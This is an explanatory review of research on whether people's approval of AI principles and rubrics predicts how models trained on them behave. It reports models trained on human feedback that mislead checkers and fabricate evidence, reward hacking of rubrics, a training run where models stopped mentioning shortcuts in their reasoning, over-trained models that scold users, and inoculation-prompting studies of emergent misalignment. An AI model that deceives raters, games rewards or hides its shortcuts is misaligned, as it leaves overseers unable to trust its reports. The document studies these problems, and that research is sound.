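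In a made-up case, ten of 1,000 drafts contain a phrase that adds 5 to readers' approval but does nothing in training. The winner will almost always be one of those ten, with an approval of about 6.5. But its expected effect is only 0.46, the same as if the team had written ten ordinary drafts and chosen the best-liked. Without the phrase, the best-liked of 1,000 drafts would have had an expected effect of 0.97. If the phrase instead lowers the effect by 1, the winner's expected effect is −0.54, and the team would have done better to pick a draft at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

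### When writers learn what readers like

So far, we have assumed that all the drafts were written before anyone scored them. In practice, a team may hold several rounds and write new drafts in the style of those that scored highest. A language model could do the same with thousands of drafts, and a developer could train it on readers' scores. The writer, whether a person or a model, then gets better at whatever raises approval, which may have little to do with how well a principle works in training.

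Suppose approval is the sum of a part that reflects the effect and a part that reflects charm, meaning everything else that readers like in a text. With r = 0.3, charm already accounts for 91% of the variance in approval (1 − 0.3²). Now the writer learns some tricks, and the drafts come to vary twice as much in charm and no more than before in effect:

new r = 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.91 × 2²) ≈ 0.155

On the original scale, the approval score of the highest-rated draft out of 100 rises from 2.5 to 4.8, but the draft's expected effect falls from 0.75 to 0.39. The team sees only the approval scores, so it would naturally conclude that its drafting had improved.

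Nobody appears to have observed this problem with principles. A study would have to rewrite principles for approval over several rounds and train models on the versions that readers approved of most in each round. The closest case is He and colleagues' search for agreement between interpreters, which produced a demand for a "song or rhyme" that human readers rejected. If the search had optimized for human approval instead, readers would have liked the result by design, so asking them again would not have revealed a problem.

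### What happens to models trained for approval

The closest evidence is about human approval of responses rather than principles. Developers have trained models on this approval for years, and researchers have checked whether the approved responses are also correct.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems, using rewards meant to imitate human judgement. They then asked people to decide whether the models' answers were right, giving them three minutes for each reading question and ten for each programming problem. After training, people's approval of the answers rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, though the answers were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted also rose, from 41.0% to 65.1% in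 one of the reading set-ups and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

The trained models had learned habits that worked on hurried checkers. On the reading task, they gave consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the code passed. Wen and colleagues point out that a developer spot-checking such a model could be deceived in the same way.

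This experiment became the standard citation for the problem, but its evidence is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the three set-ups, reran it and found no support for the original claims. The other two remain untested. The programming reward also looks easy to exploit from its description alone, because a program earned it by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Still, Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general idea that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

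Other evidence for that idea doesn't depend on the disputed code. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, which the paper gives as a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language the study counted: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

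In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded two small Qwen models only for how far they shifted a listener's belief, not for honesty. With a listener profiled as "stubborn", the smaller model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86. In arguments drawn from Old Bailey trials, the models invented about one claim per game at first and more than six after 100 training steps. They also invented more claims when showing a house or discussing nutrition, which they had not practised.

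In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o so flattering that people couldn't rely on it, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The paper also cites earlier work showing that human raters tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful.

How much of this carries over to principles is a matter of judgement. The problem should be worse for principles in one respect, because a reader with enough time can check an answer about a passage against the passage, but can't check a principle against anything until somebody trains a model on it. It should be milder in other respects, since a one-sentence principle has no room for invented statistics, and three rounds of feedback on a committee's draft apply far less pressure than reinforcement learning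 does. A long constitution that argues for its rules, as Anthropic's now does, leaves more room for prose that persuades readers without helping the model. It is unknown whether anyone has written such prose by accident.

### Training hard on an agreeable text

A sound principle can also go wrong when a model is rewarded for following it more and more. Bai and colleagues saw this with the first constitution and called it Goodharting. Their over-trained models answered most hostile prompts with the same reassurance and sometimes scolded the people who had sent them.

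Scolding and soothing are nearly opposite in tone, but the same comparisons can produce both. If a judge usually prefers the response that shows more concern about harm, the preference model learns that concern raises the score. Its training data includes few pairs in which one response shows far too much concern, because the model that wrote the responses rarely showed that much. Reinforcement learning then keeps adding concern, since the scores don't fall when there is too much.

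To fix this, Bai and colleagues rewrote some of their principles so that the judge would avoid responses that were "too preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive". They had the impression that the scolding became less common, but they did not count how often it happened. Few readers would have objected to the earlier wording or thought to add a warning against being obnoxious. The researchers added it after reading what the model wrote.

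The new wording did not guarantee good results either. In Kyrychenko and colleagues' study, the principle asking for ethical awareness without condescension had the lowest win rate. This may be because the small judge model was bad at applying a principle that asks for more of one thing and less of another.

### Winning on the rubric and losing without it

Rubrics seem to protect against this, because they replace one broad idea of quality with many specific criteria that people can read. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protection works by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A single AI judge marked the responses during training. For evaluation, they used a panel of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini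 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

This design distinguishes a bad judge from a bad rubric. If the panel, using the same rubric, rejects points that the training judge awarded, the judge is at fault. If the panel agrees that the response meets the rubric but finds the response worse when judging without it, the rubric is at fault.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the model's reward kept rising while the panel's marks levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly earned points that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

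The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit to responses that met half of a criterion, such as giving the dose but not the warning. They also credited claims that a response only hinted at, and accepted responses that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

The result with the better judge matters more for anyone who chooses criteria by reading them, because the problem there came mostly from the text of the criteria. The panel compared the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

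| Quality, scored from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics' contents may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the share of "contains" criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and made more claims, more of them false.

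This imbalance would be hard to notice by reading the criteria, because each one describes something that belongs in a good answer. A list of what to include is also much easier to write than a list of all the ways an answer can be misleading or tedious. Changing how the criteria are added up can't penalize a fault that none of them mentions.

HealthBench, a common external test of medical conversations, would not have revealed the problem either. The model trained with the better judge kept improving on it until the end. But HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, and 76.1% of its weight also goes to criteria that reward a response for including something.

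These results call for caution because all the graders were AI models and each configuration was trained only once. Judges without a rubric may also simply dislike length, though that wouldn't explain the extra false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues show that the decline accompanied the gains on "contains" criteria, but not that the imbalance caused it. Testing that would require training again with more weight on errors and omissions. The researchers also had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the point where the panel's marks peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training and limit the damage from a poor judge.

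### A rule against shortcuts that changed what the model wrote

Hardly anyone would object to the principle that an AI system shouldn't take shortcuts to a high score. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty on shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

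The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage. Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words to do with gaming the task became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that usually go with shortcuts became 26% more common. At the start, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them, and by the end 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled:

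1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since the model might have learned those anyway.

Training had made the model's reasoning look better but less accurate, and both the approved rule and the reasoning had become poor guides to what the model did. Anyone who had approved the rule and then read the reasoning to check whether it was working would still have been pleased. The same could happen with a principle such as "be honest about your limitations" if the judge can see only whether a response sounds modest.

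### The case for modest selection

A developer might reasonably reply that some selection on approval is still better than none. As long as r is positive, the draft that readers prefer out of two is more likely to have the better effect, and every entry in the selection table is above zero.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated. It concludes that optimizing for a measure, "however weakly", makes missing the target more likely. This is right if the target is the effect predicted from the score. A team that expects an effect of 2.5 and gets 0.75 has missed that target, but it has still done better than a team that chose at random, and it can avoid the disappointment by discounting the score.

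The largest gains also come early. Going from one draft to ten raises the winner's expected approval by 1.54, going from ten to 100 adds 0.97, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73. The risks grow as the search continues, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an extremely charming draft and a longer contest gives writers more time to learn what wins. A developer who stops at ten drafts, all written before anyone sees a score, gets about three-fifths of the benefit of 100 with much less of either risk.

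Public votes can select even less strictly. In Collective Constitutional AI, 95 ideas had to come from 275 statements, so the vote mostly removed what people disliked. Keeping the best-liked third of a large pool gives an average approval about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. If approval and effect correlate at r = 0.3, the average effect is about 0.33 standard deviations above the mean. That gain is small, but charm is unlikely to dominate the selection when a third of the candidates get through.

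The value of r probably depends on what readers are choosing between. It may be fairly high when the candidates cover different subjects, as with the two constitutions that Bell and colleagues compared, only one of which mentioned safety. Among 100 rewordings of one principle, r could be close to zero. Readers would see little difference between "harmless, helpful, and honest" and the same words in another order, and any preference they expressed would be mostly about style. Yet the order had a considerable effect on the judge in C3AI. A team can therefore rely more on the public's answers about which subjects a constitution should cover than on their answers about which of several polished sentences sounds best.

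Approval can also help a team choose which drafts to test by training. Suppose the team has the same 100 drafts, with r = 0.3, and can train only five models. If it tests five drafts at random and keeps the best, it can expect an effect of about 1.16. If it tests the five drafts readers liked most, it can expect about 1.7, compared with 0.75 for choosing the readers' favourite without testing. These figures assume that one training run measures a draft's effect exactly. Random differences between runs would shrink the advantage, and the team would need several runs per draft.

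## Can instructions people would reject train better behaviour?

Putting the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of flawed training examples can make the resulting model much less malicious, even though almost anyone would reject that sentence. A team that trains on the best-liked of several drafts assumes that approval and effect go together at least weakly, but this example shows that they don't for every text used in training.

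The technique is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) published it in October 2025, in separate papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. It is meant for a developer whose training examples teach something useful and something bad together, such as solutions to programming problems that cheat by passing only the visible test. Writing better examples may cost too much, so the developer instead adds an explicit request for cheating to every prompt, fine-tunes the model on the same solutions, and removes the request after training.

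### Why asking for it helps

Fine-tuning makes the example responses more likely. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that adds two numbers, and the example solution always returns 5 because the only visible test is 2 + 3. A model that normally writes honest code would give this solution a low probability, so training has to change the model a lot, and one way to fit the examples is to cheat in general. If the prompt instead asks for code that works only on the test, the model would have written something similar anyway. Fitting the example then requires little change to the model's general habits, though training can still teach it other things, such as correct Python syntax.

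Wichers and colleagues put this into a rough formula:

change in the behaviour without the instruction = k × (level the examples teach − level the instruction already produces)

Here k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. In a hypothetical case, a model cheats on 10% of problems before training and learns from the examples to cheat on 80%, and k is 1.

| Instruction during training | Cheating it produces before training | Change from training | Cheating afterwards, without the instruction |
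|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | +70 points | 80% |
| A mild request to cheat | 50% | +30 points | 40% |
| A strong request to cheat | 80% | 0 | 10% |

The formula predicts that the instructions that produce the most bad behaviour before training will protect best. Wichers and colleagues tested this by comparing many instructions, and found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, they report that some instructions protected the model even though none had made it cheat before training. The prediction may have failed there because that model had never learned to follow instructions.

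One explanation for why the technique works is that the request gives permission, so a model that cheats is still being obedient. In a discussion under the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project says this was the original theory, but now thinks the request works by making the model behave worse than the examples do. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with a small set of extra weights that produced the bad behaviour, and removed these weights after training. Across nine set-ups, this suppressed the bad behaviour more than the instructions did on average, though it also weakened the good behaviour more, and the margins of error were wide. The result offers some support for the newer view, because weights can't grant permission, so permission doesn't seem to be necessary.

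### Four sets of flawed examples

Wichers and colleagues tried the technique on small open models in four settings.

| What the examples taught | Instruction added in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Write code that works on this test and fails on other inputs | With two of four such instructions, the trained model solved more problems correctly than the untrained one, although every example cheated |
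| High scores for any restaurant review that mentions ambience | Reviews in the ambience category have higher sentiment | The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the misleading pattern had cost |
| Agreeing with users whose maths was always right | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Most such instructions made the model agree less with wrong solutions |
| Persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit | Write a very mean and disrespectful response | Four of five such instructions reduced harassment more than a request for politeness added only after training |

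Unrelated instructions, such as one against writing code in C#, did much worse, so the content of the request mattered. Small changes in wording mattered too. On the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective.

The maths results are also weaker than they appear in the table. A model trained with instructions to praise the user praised users less but still agreed with their mistakes. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* uses a version of the task rebuilt to remove shortcuts, and reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a false claim.

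### Learning one habit and not the other

Tan and colleagues tested whether an instruction could stop a model from learning one habit while it still learned another. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", it answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

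They then studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example also starts misbehaving in unrelated ways. For instance, models trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the unrelated misbehaviour on three datasets, including one that contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset, such as writing insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar effect in three other models, where a strong instruction cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, a larger drop than irrelevant instructions produced.

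A sentence can work this way without describing any behaviour. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model to answer in Spanish whenever its prompt said "You are Bob." They then used that sentence as the added instruction while training on Spanish answers in capitals, and it blocked the Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. A similar sentence about Alice, whom the model associated with capitals, was less effective. People could not approve or reject "You are Bob" on its merits, because its effect came from what this model had learned earlier.

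### The behaviour can come back

Inoculation often hides a behaviour rather than removing it. Tan and colleagues noticed that the prompt "You write secure code" brought back misaligned answers in models inoculated during training on insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that other harmless prompts did the same, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

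In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as those examples. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The instruction failed to suppress the persona in one model, which they left out of the later analysis. The other nine almost never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did when the researchers restored it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also revived the persona at a substantial rate. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models trained in the same way.

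In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for what the prompts that revive misbehaviour have in common. Their inoculated 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) and 48.1% of the time with the one used in training. Across many other prompts, they tested two predictors of how much misbehaviour would return: how close the prompt's text was in meaning to the training instruction, and how close the model's internal state just before answering was to its state during training.

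| Behaviour and model size | Correlation with similarity of text | Correlation with similarity of internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | −0.19 | 0.92 |

For capital letters, comparing the texts was misleading. The correlations suggest that a developer should examine the model's internal state as well as the prompt, though they don't prove that the internal state causes the behaviour to return.

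Some of the apparent success of inoculation may also come from testing a model with a different prompt from the one used in training. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, trained models on insecure code with Qwen's default prompt, which names the company that made it and adds "You are a helpful assistant." Testing them with only that last sentence produced significantly less misalignment than using the same prompt in training and testing, although neither prompt asks for bad behaviour. A model can tie whatever it learns, good or bad, to a phrase that appears in every training example. Using thousands of rephrasings weakened this tie and often restored the good behaviour, but in most of their set-ups the bad behaviour returned too. Most of these results come from one training run each.

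Better training data can reduce the problem. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that it had written itself, harmless and opposite prompts no longer caused misalignment. The original instruction still caused it in about 12% of answers, compared with 22% when another model had written the examples. Including written reasoning also reduced misalignment under the original instruction in DeepSeek-V3.1, to 3.1% from 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

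The technique also requires a developer to know which bad behaviour to ask for. Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models became more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to, and that longer training seemed to weaken the protection.

### A training prompt is not a principle

The same words can have opposite effects on a model, depending on whether they go to the AI judge or to the model in training. If a judge received the principle "Choose the response that is most malicious", it would pick malicious responses and training would reward them. An inoculation prompt goes to the model in training, where it leaves the examples the same but affects how much the model has to change to fit them. So none of this suggests that developers should write malicious constitutions.

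People might not reject inoculation prompts; nobody appears to have asked them. Most readers would surely reject "You are a malicious, evil assistant" if they saw it alone, but they might accept it after learning that the developer will pair it with bad examples and then remove it. Approval of a training text therefore means little unless readers know how the developer will use it. The instruction in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes an explanation of its purpose. It says "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" (reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating) and adds that this will help the developers find weaknesses in their training tasks.

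### Rules found by search

A text can also train or guide models well without appealing to anyone in particular. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) used a computer to search for the rules that worked best in a simulated society, and compared them with rules based on the widely admired values of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

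The society consists of six AI agents on a grid of 36 squares. One team of three collects wood for a shelter, and the other collects stone and gems for a market. On each of 40 turns, an agent can do one thing, such as move, gather, deposit, send a message, steal or attack. After every tenth turn, an "Overseer" eliminates whichever agent has deposited least. Each set of rules receives a score, which can't fall below zero:

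score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is the average completion of the two projects, survival is the share of agents left at the end, and conflict is a capped count of attacks and thefts.

The search began with rules that told agents to sabotage their opponents. Over 30 rounds, a language model saw how candidate rules had scored and rewrote them, and the best versions survived. The winning set has seven rules in order of priority:

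1. If carrying anything the team needs, deposit it at once.
2. Keep your deposits above those of the lowest teammate.
3. Otherwise, gather what the team needs.
4. Move towards whatever the team lacks most.
5. Give any surplus to nearby teammates.
6. Announce a find only if the square holds at least two needed resources.
7. Don't attack or steal unless attacked on the same turn.

Kumar and colleagues ran each set of rules ten times.

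| Rules | Productivity | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 26% | 100% | 10.2% | 0 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 0% | 62.2% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% | 0.332 |
| Found by search | 91% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.556 |

The agents with the admired values talked too much. Their rule on honesty also told them to share accurate information about resources. One agent holding wood reasoned from this rule that it should tell its teammates, so it used its turn to announce that it was on its way to deposit the wood. Under the winning rules, it would have deposited the wood without saying anything. Agents following those rules sent only three public messages in one game.

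This is a plausible example of an agreeable principle with an unwanted effect, but the comparison favours the winning rules, which are instructions for this particular game, refined by repeated play, while the admired values are general. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude wrote its rules knowing the objective, but the prompt they print omits the scoring formula and describes the game as having "no explicit winner". People who knew the formula and could watch a few games might also have come up with "deposit first". The agents received all the rules as instructions, so the study doesn't show what training on them would do.

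The productivity figures also don't fit the published rules. The two projects need 300 units in total, so 91% is about 273. An agent can gather one unit per turn, so six agents could gather at most 240 in 40 turns, even if the Overseer eliminated nobody. Either the description is incomplete or the study calculates productivity differently. The size of the gap in scores depends on this calculation, but the large difference in messages doesn't.

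### Would people accept the score?

Kumar and colleagues call their measure a "Societal Stability Score". The Overseer always removes four of the six agents, so survival can't exceed one-third, and it was exactly one-third for the last three sets of rules in the table. Neither the admired values nor the winning rules led to any conflict, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from productivity. Changing the weights couldn't reverse the ranking as long as productivity had a positive weight.

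Many people would hesitate to call a society stable when it loses two-thirds of its members. They might also dislike the second winning rule, that agents should stay ahead of the weakest teammate so that the Overseer eliminates somebody else. The winning society also did not meet the study's own definition of success, which requires both teams to finish their projects. Finishing both without conflict would score 0.6, but the ten runs scored between 0.55 and 0.57.

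The score doesn't include honesty. Someone who values honesty only because it helps a team build things could accept this and would have good reason to prefer the winning rules, but someone who thinks agents owe one another the truth would not accept it, and could still prefer the honest society after seeing the results. Because the search selects only for a higher score, it can also sacrifice anything the score leaves out, which is another route to a Goodhart effect. Kumar and colleagues chose the measure themselves, so to find out whether approval failed here, researchers would have to ask people what they want from such a society before comparing the rules.

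## Which tests predict a principle's effect better than approval does?

A developer who doubts that approval of a principle predicts a model's behaviour can test the principle in other ways before training a full-size model on it. The cheapest tests need only an AI judge and some responses for it to evaluate, while the most expensive involve training models and paying people to compare them.

| Test, from cheapest to most expensive | What it can detect | What it can miss |
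|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on response pairs that people have already compared | A judge that uses the principle to pick responses people dislike | Problems with responses unlike any in the pairs |
| The same pairs with the principle reworded | Verdicts that depend on the phrasing | A misreading that every wording produces |
| The same pairs with several judges | A principle that models interpret differently | A misreading that the judges share |
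| Removing one principle at a time | A principle that changes nothing, or outweighs the others | An effect that two principles share, since removing either leaves the other in place |
| A small training run | Exaggeration and tricks that the model learns from the reward | What a larger model or a longer run would do |
| Blind human comparison of the trained models | Whether people prefer the result | Rare failures, and errors that raters can't spot |

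Judging 1,000 pairs with one wording and one judge takes 1,000 short model calls. Using five wordings and three judges takes 15,000, which is still far less work than training. But judges can agree and still be too lenient. *RUBAS* (2026) uses rubrics to train AI agents to behave safely. Three models each wrote a version of the same rubrics, and these versions scored responses in broadly similar ways, but a version that people had revised was generally stricter.

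Removing a principle and recalculating the labels takes little compute, while training again without the principle takes much more. In the wasps' nest example, dropping one of the three caution principles raises the average label for the helpful response from 0.45 to 0.50, so the preference model no longer favors either response.

A small training run can be inexpensive. In *Autorubric* (2026), training a model on about 320 prompts for 50 steps cost about $12 in judge fees, not counting the computing. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over the first three passes through the data, then fell in the last two. A developer can also watch for warning signs during training. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, had models write their own rubrics over several rounds of training and tracked the share of rewards at either extreme. In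 a 30-billion-parameter model, this share rose from 5% to 20% one round before the model's score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7.

Comparing the finished models takes many human judgments because the differences are usually small. If people prefer one model 55% of the time, a study needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling this apart from an even split.

### Judging a text by its responses

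Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, tested whether a model can choose the better of two rubrics by reading them. They took existing rubrics and had a model add to each one a criterion that sounded plausible but would make responses worse. Two other models then tried to pick the original, either by reading both texts or by comparing responses written to fit them. The study used 200 pairs from each of three benchmarks, and guessing would be right half the time.

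| Source of the rubrics | DeepSeek, reading the texts | DeepSeek, comparing responses | Gemini, reading the texts | Gemini, comparing responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 72% | 84% | 36% | 77% |
| HealthBench | 40% | 91% | 15% | 76% |
| ResearchQA | 38% | 73% | 34% | 65% |

Models that read both versions did worse than guessing in five of the six cases, probably because the harmful version always had one more criterion and so looked more thorough. All the readers were models, and people might do better. A model designed the added criteria to be harmful, but no model was trained on them to confirm that they are.

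The full method in *Rubrics on Trial* uses two pairs of responses to decide whether to add a criterion. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion asks for at least two separate reasoning steps. For the first pair, a model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it to break the criterion. The edit can remove all the reasoning and leave a bare answer, which looks worse and makes the criterion seem useful. For the second pair, the model therefore starts with the best response it can write that breaks the criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3", and edits it to meet the criterion. Splitting one good reason into two steps adds nothing, so the method rejects the criterion.

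There is a mathematical argument for why comparing responses should predict the result of training. Assume that training changes a model only as much as it must for every response to satisfy the rubric. The trained model then writes the same satisfactory responses as before, in the same proportions, and none of the others. This gives

expected quality after training = average quality of the original model's responses that satisfy the rubric

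Suppose a model writes 100 replies to the office worker who wants to sing, and a judge passes 40 of them as respectful. People rate those 40 at 5.5 out of 10 on average and the other 60 at 6.5, which makes the average for all 100 replies 6.1. Without training anything, a developer could expect training towards this judge's idea of respect to lower the average rating from 6.1 to 5.5.

Training moves a model beyond the responses it already tends to write, as the ever longer medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study show. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for unusual responses that a rubric would wrongly reward. An attacker model writes a response that meets every criterion but does the task badly. For example, it might correctly name Paris as the capital of France and then say that it is in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model rewrites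 the rubric until the bad response loses points.

The rubrics improved more when the attacker wrote out a bad response than when it only described possible faults. The finished rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% when the attacker only described faults and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. A drafting committee that tries to imagine how a principle could go wrong might likewise gain more from writing out the bad response.

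Attacks can expose criteria that look careful but reward a falsehood. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks in which the evidence can't support the answer the user demands. One task asks for a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, though the evidence includes no trials of prevention. One criterion in a model-written rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no effect. An answer claiming 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36. Attackers succeeded on 8% to 26% of a standard set of 150 tasks, depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubrics.

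The attacks' success rate depends heavily on the checker used to judge whether answers are dishonest. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores and changed only the checker's set-up, and the measured success rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7% depending on the set-up. A successful attack is useful because a person can read it and see the fault, but the overall rate is a poor guide to how safe a principle is.

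### Do better test results lead to better models?

The two studies led by Yang allow a rough check because both used response pairs to test several methods of writing rubrics, then trained models with them. The methods include asking a model directly for a rubric, two checklist methods called TICK and RocketEval, and Chasing the Tail, which refines criteria by comparing strong responses. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three trained models. The win rate is measured against a fixed set of GPT-4 Turbo responses and adjusted for length.

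| How the rubrics were written | Pair accuracy, *Rubrics on Trial* | Win rate after training | Pair accuracy, *Rubric Armor* | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 71.1% | 31.9% | 70.1% | 30.2% |
| TICK | 71.6% | 29.6% | 71.0% | 29.2% |
| RocketEval | 73.3% | 31.9% | 73.0% | 32.4% |
| Chasing the Tail | 76.0% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 31.9% |
| The study's own method | 79.2% | 38.5% | 77.1% | 33.6% |

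Each study reports five measures for each of its three models, and each measure allows ten comparisons between two methods. Across both studies, the method with the higher pair accuracy also produced the better model after training in 256 of 300 comparisons, or 85%. Without the researchers' own methods, the figure is 141 of 180, or 78%.

Small differences in pair accuracy did not predict which method would produce the better model. TICK beat the direct request by less than one percentage point in both studies, but led to a worse model on 19 of the 30 measures. Small differences after training may not mean much either. Both papers tested the same three models before training, and their scores for the same model differed by up to 1.7 points, which is more than *Rubric Armor*'s lead in the table.

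The choice of evaluator may also have inflated these results. In both studies, GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics to the response pairs and during training, and the larger GPT-4.1 judged the finished models. If both give higher scores to the same features, such as confident openings, training will teach the model to produce those features, and GPT-4.1 will then rate it more highly. Adjusting for length and formatting removes only the most familiar of these shared biases. *Rubrics on Trial* found that its advantage carried over to medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, but GPT-4.1 applied those criteria too.

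Evaluators from other model families reduce this risk. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite questions as better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. Before training with the rubric, they checked that an AI judge applying it ranked good rewrites above poor ones and agreed with expert grades they had set aside.

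The trained model's queries found a document with the answer among the top three results up to 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% both for the original questions and for a model trained without the rubric. Two judges not involved in the training also gave slightly higher marks to answers based on those documents, averaging 0.755 instead of 0.743. The researchers didn't train on any rubric that had failed their check, so the study can't show that passing the check predicts success.

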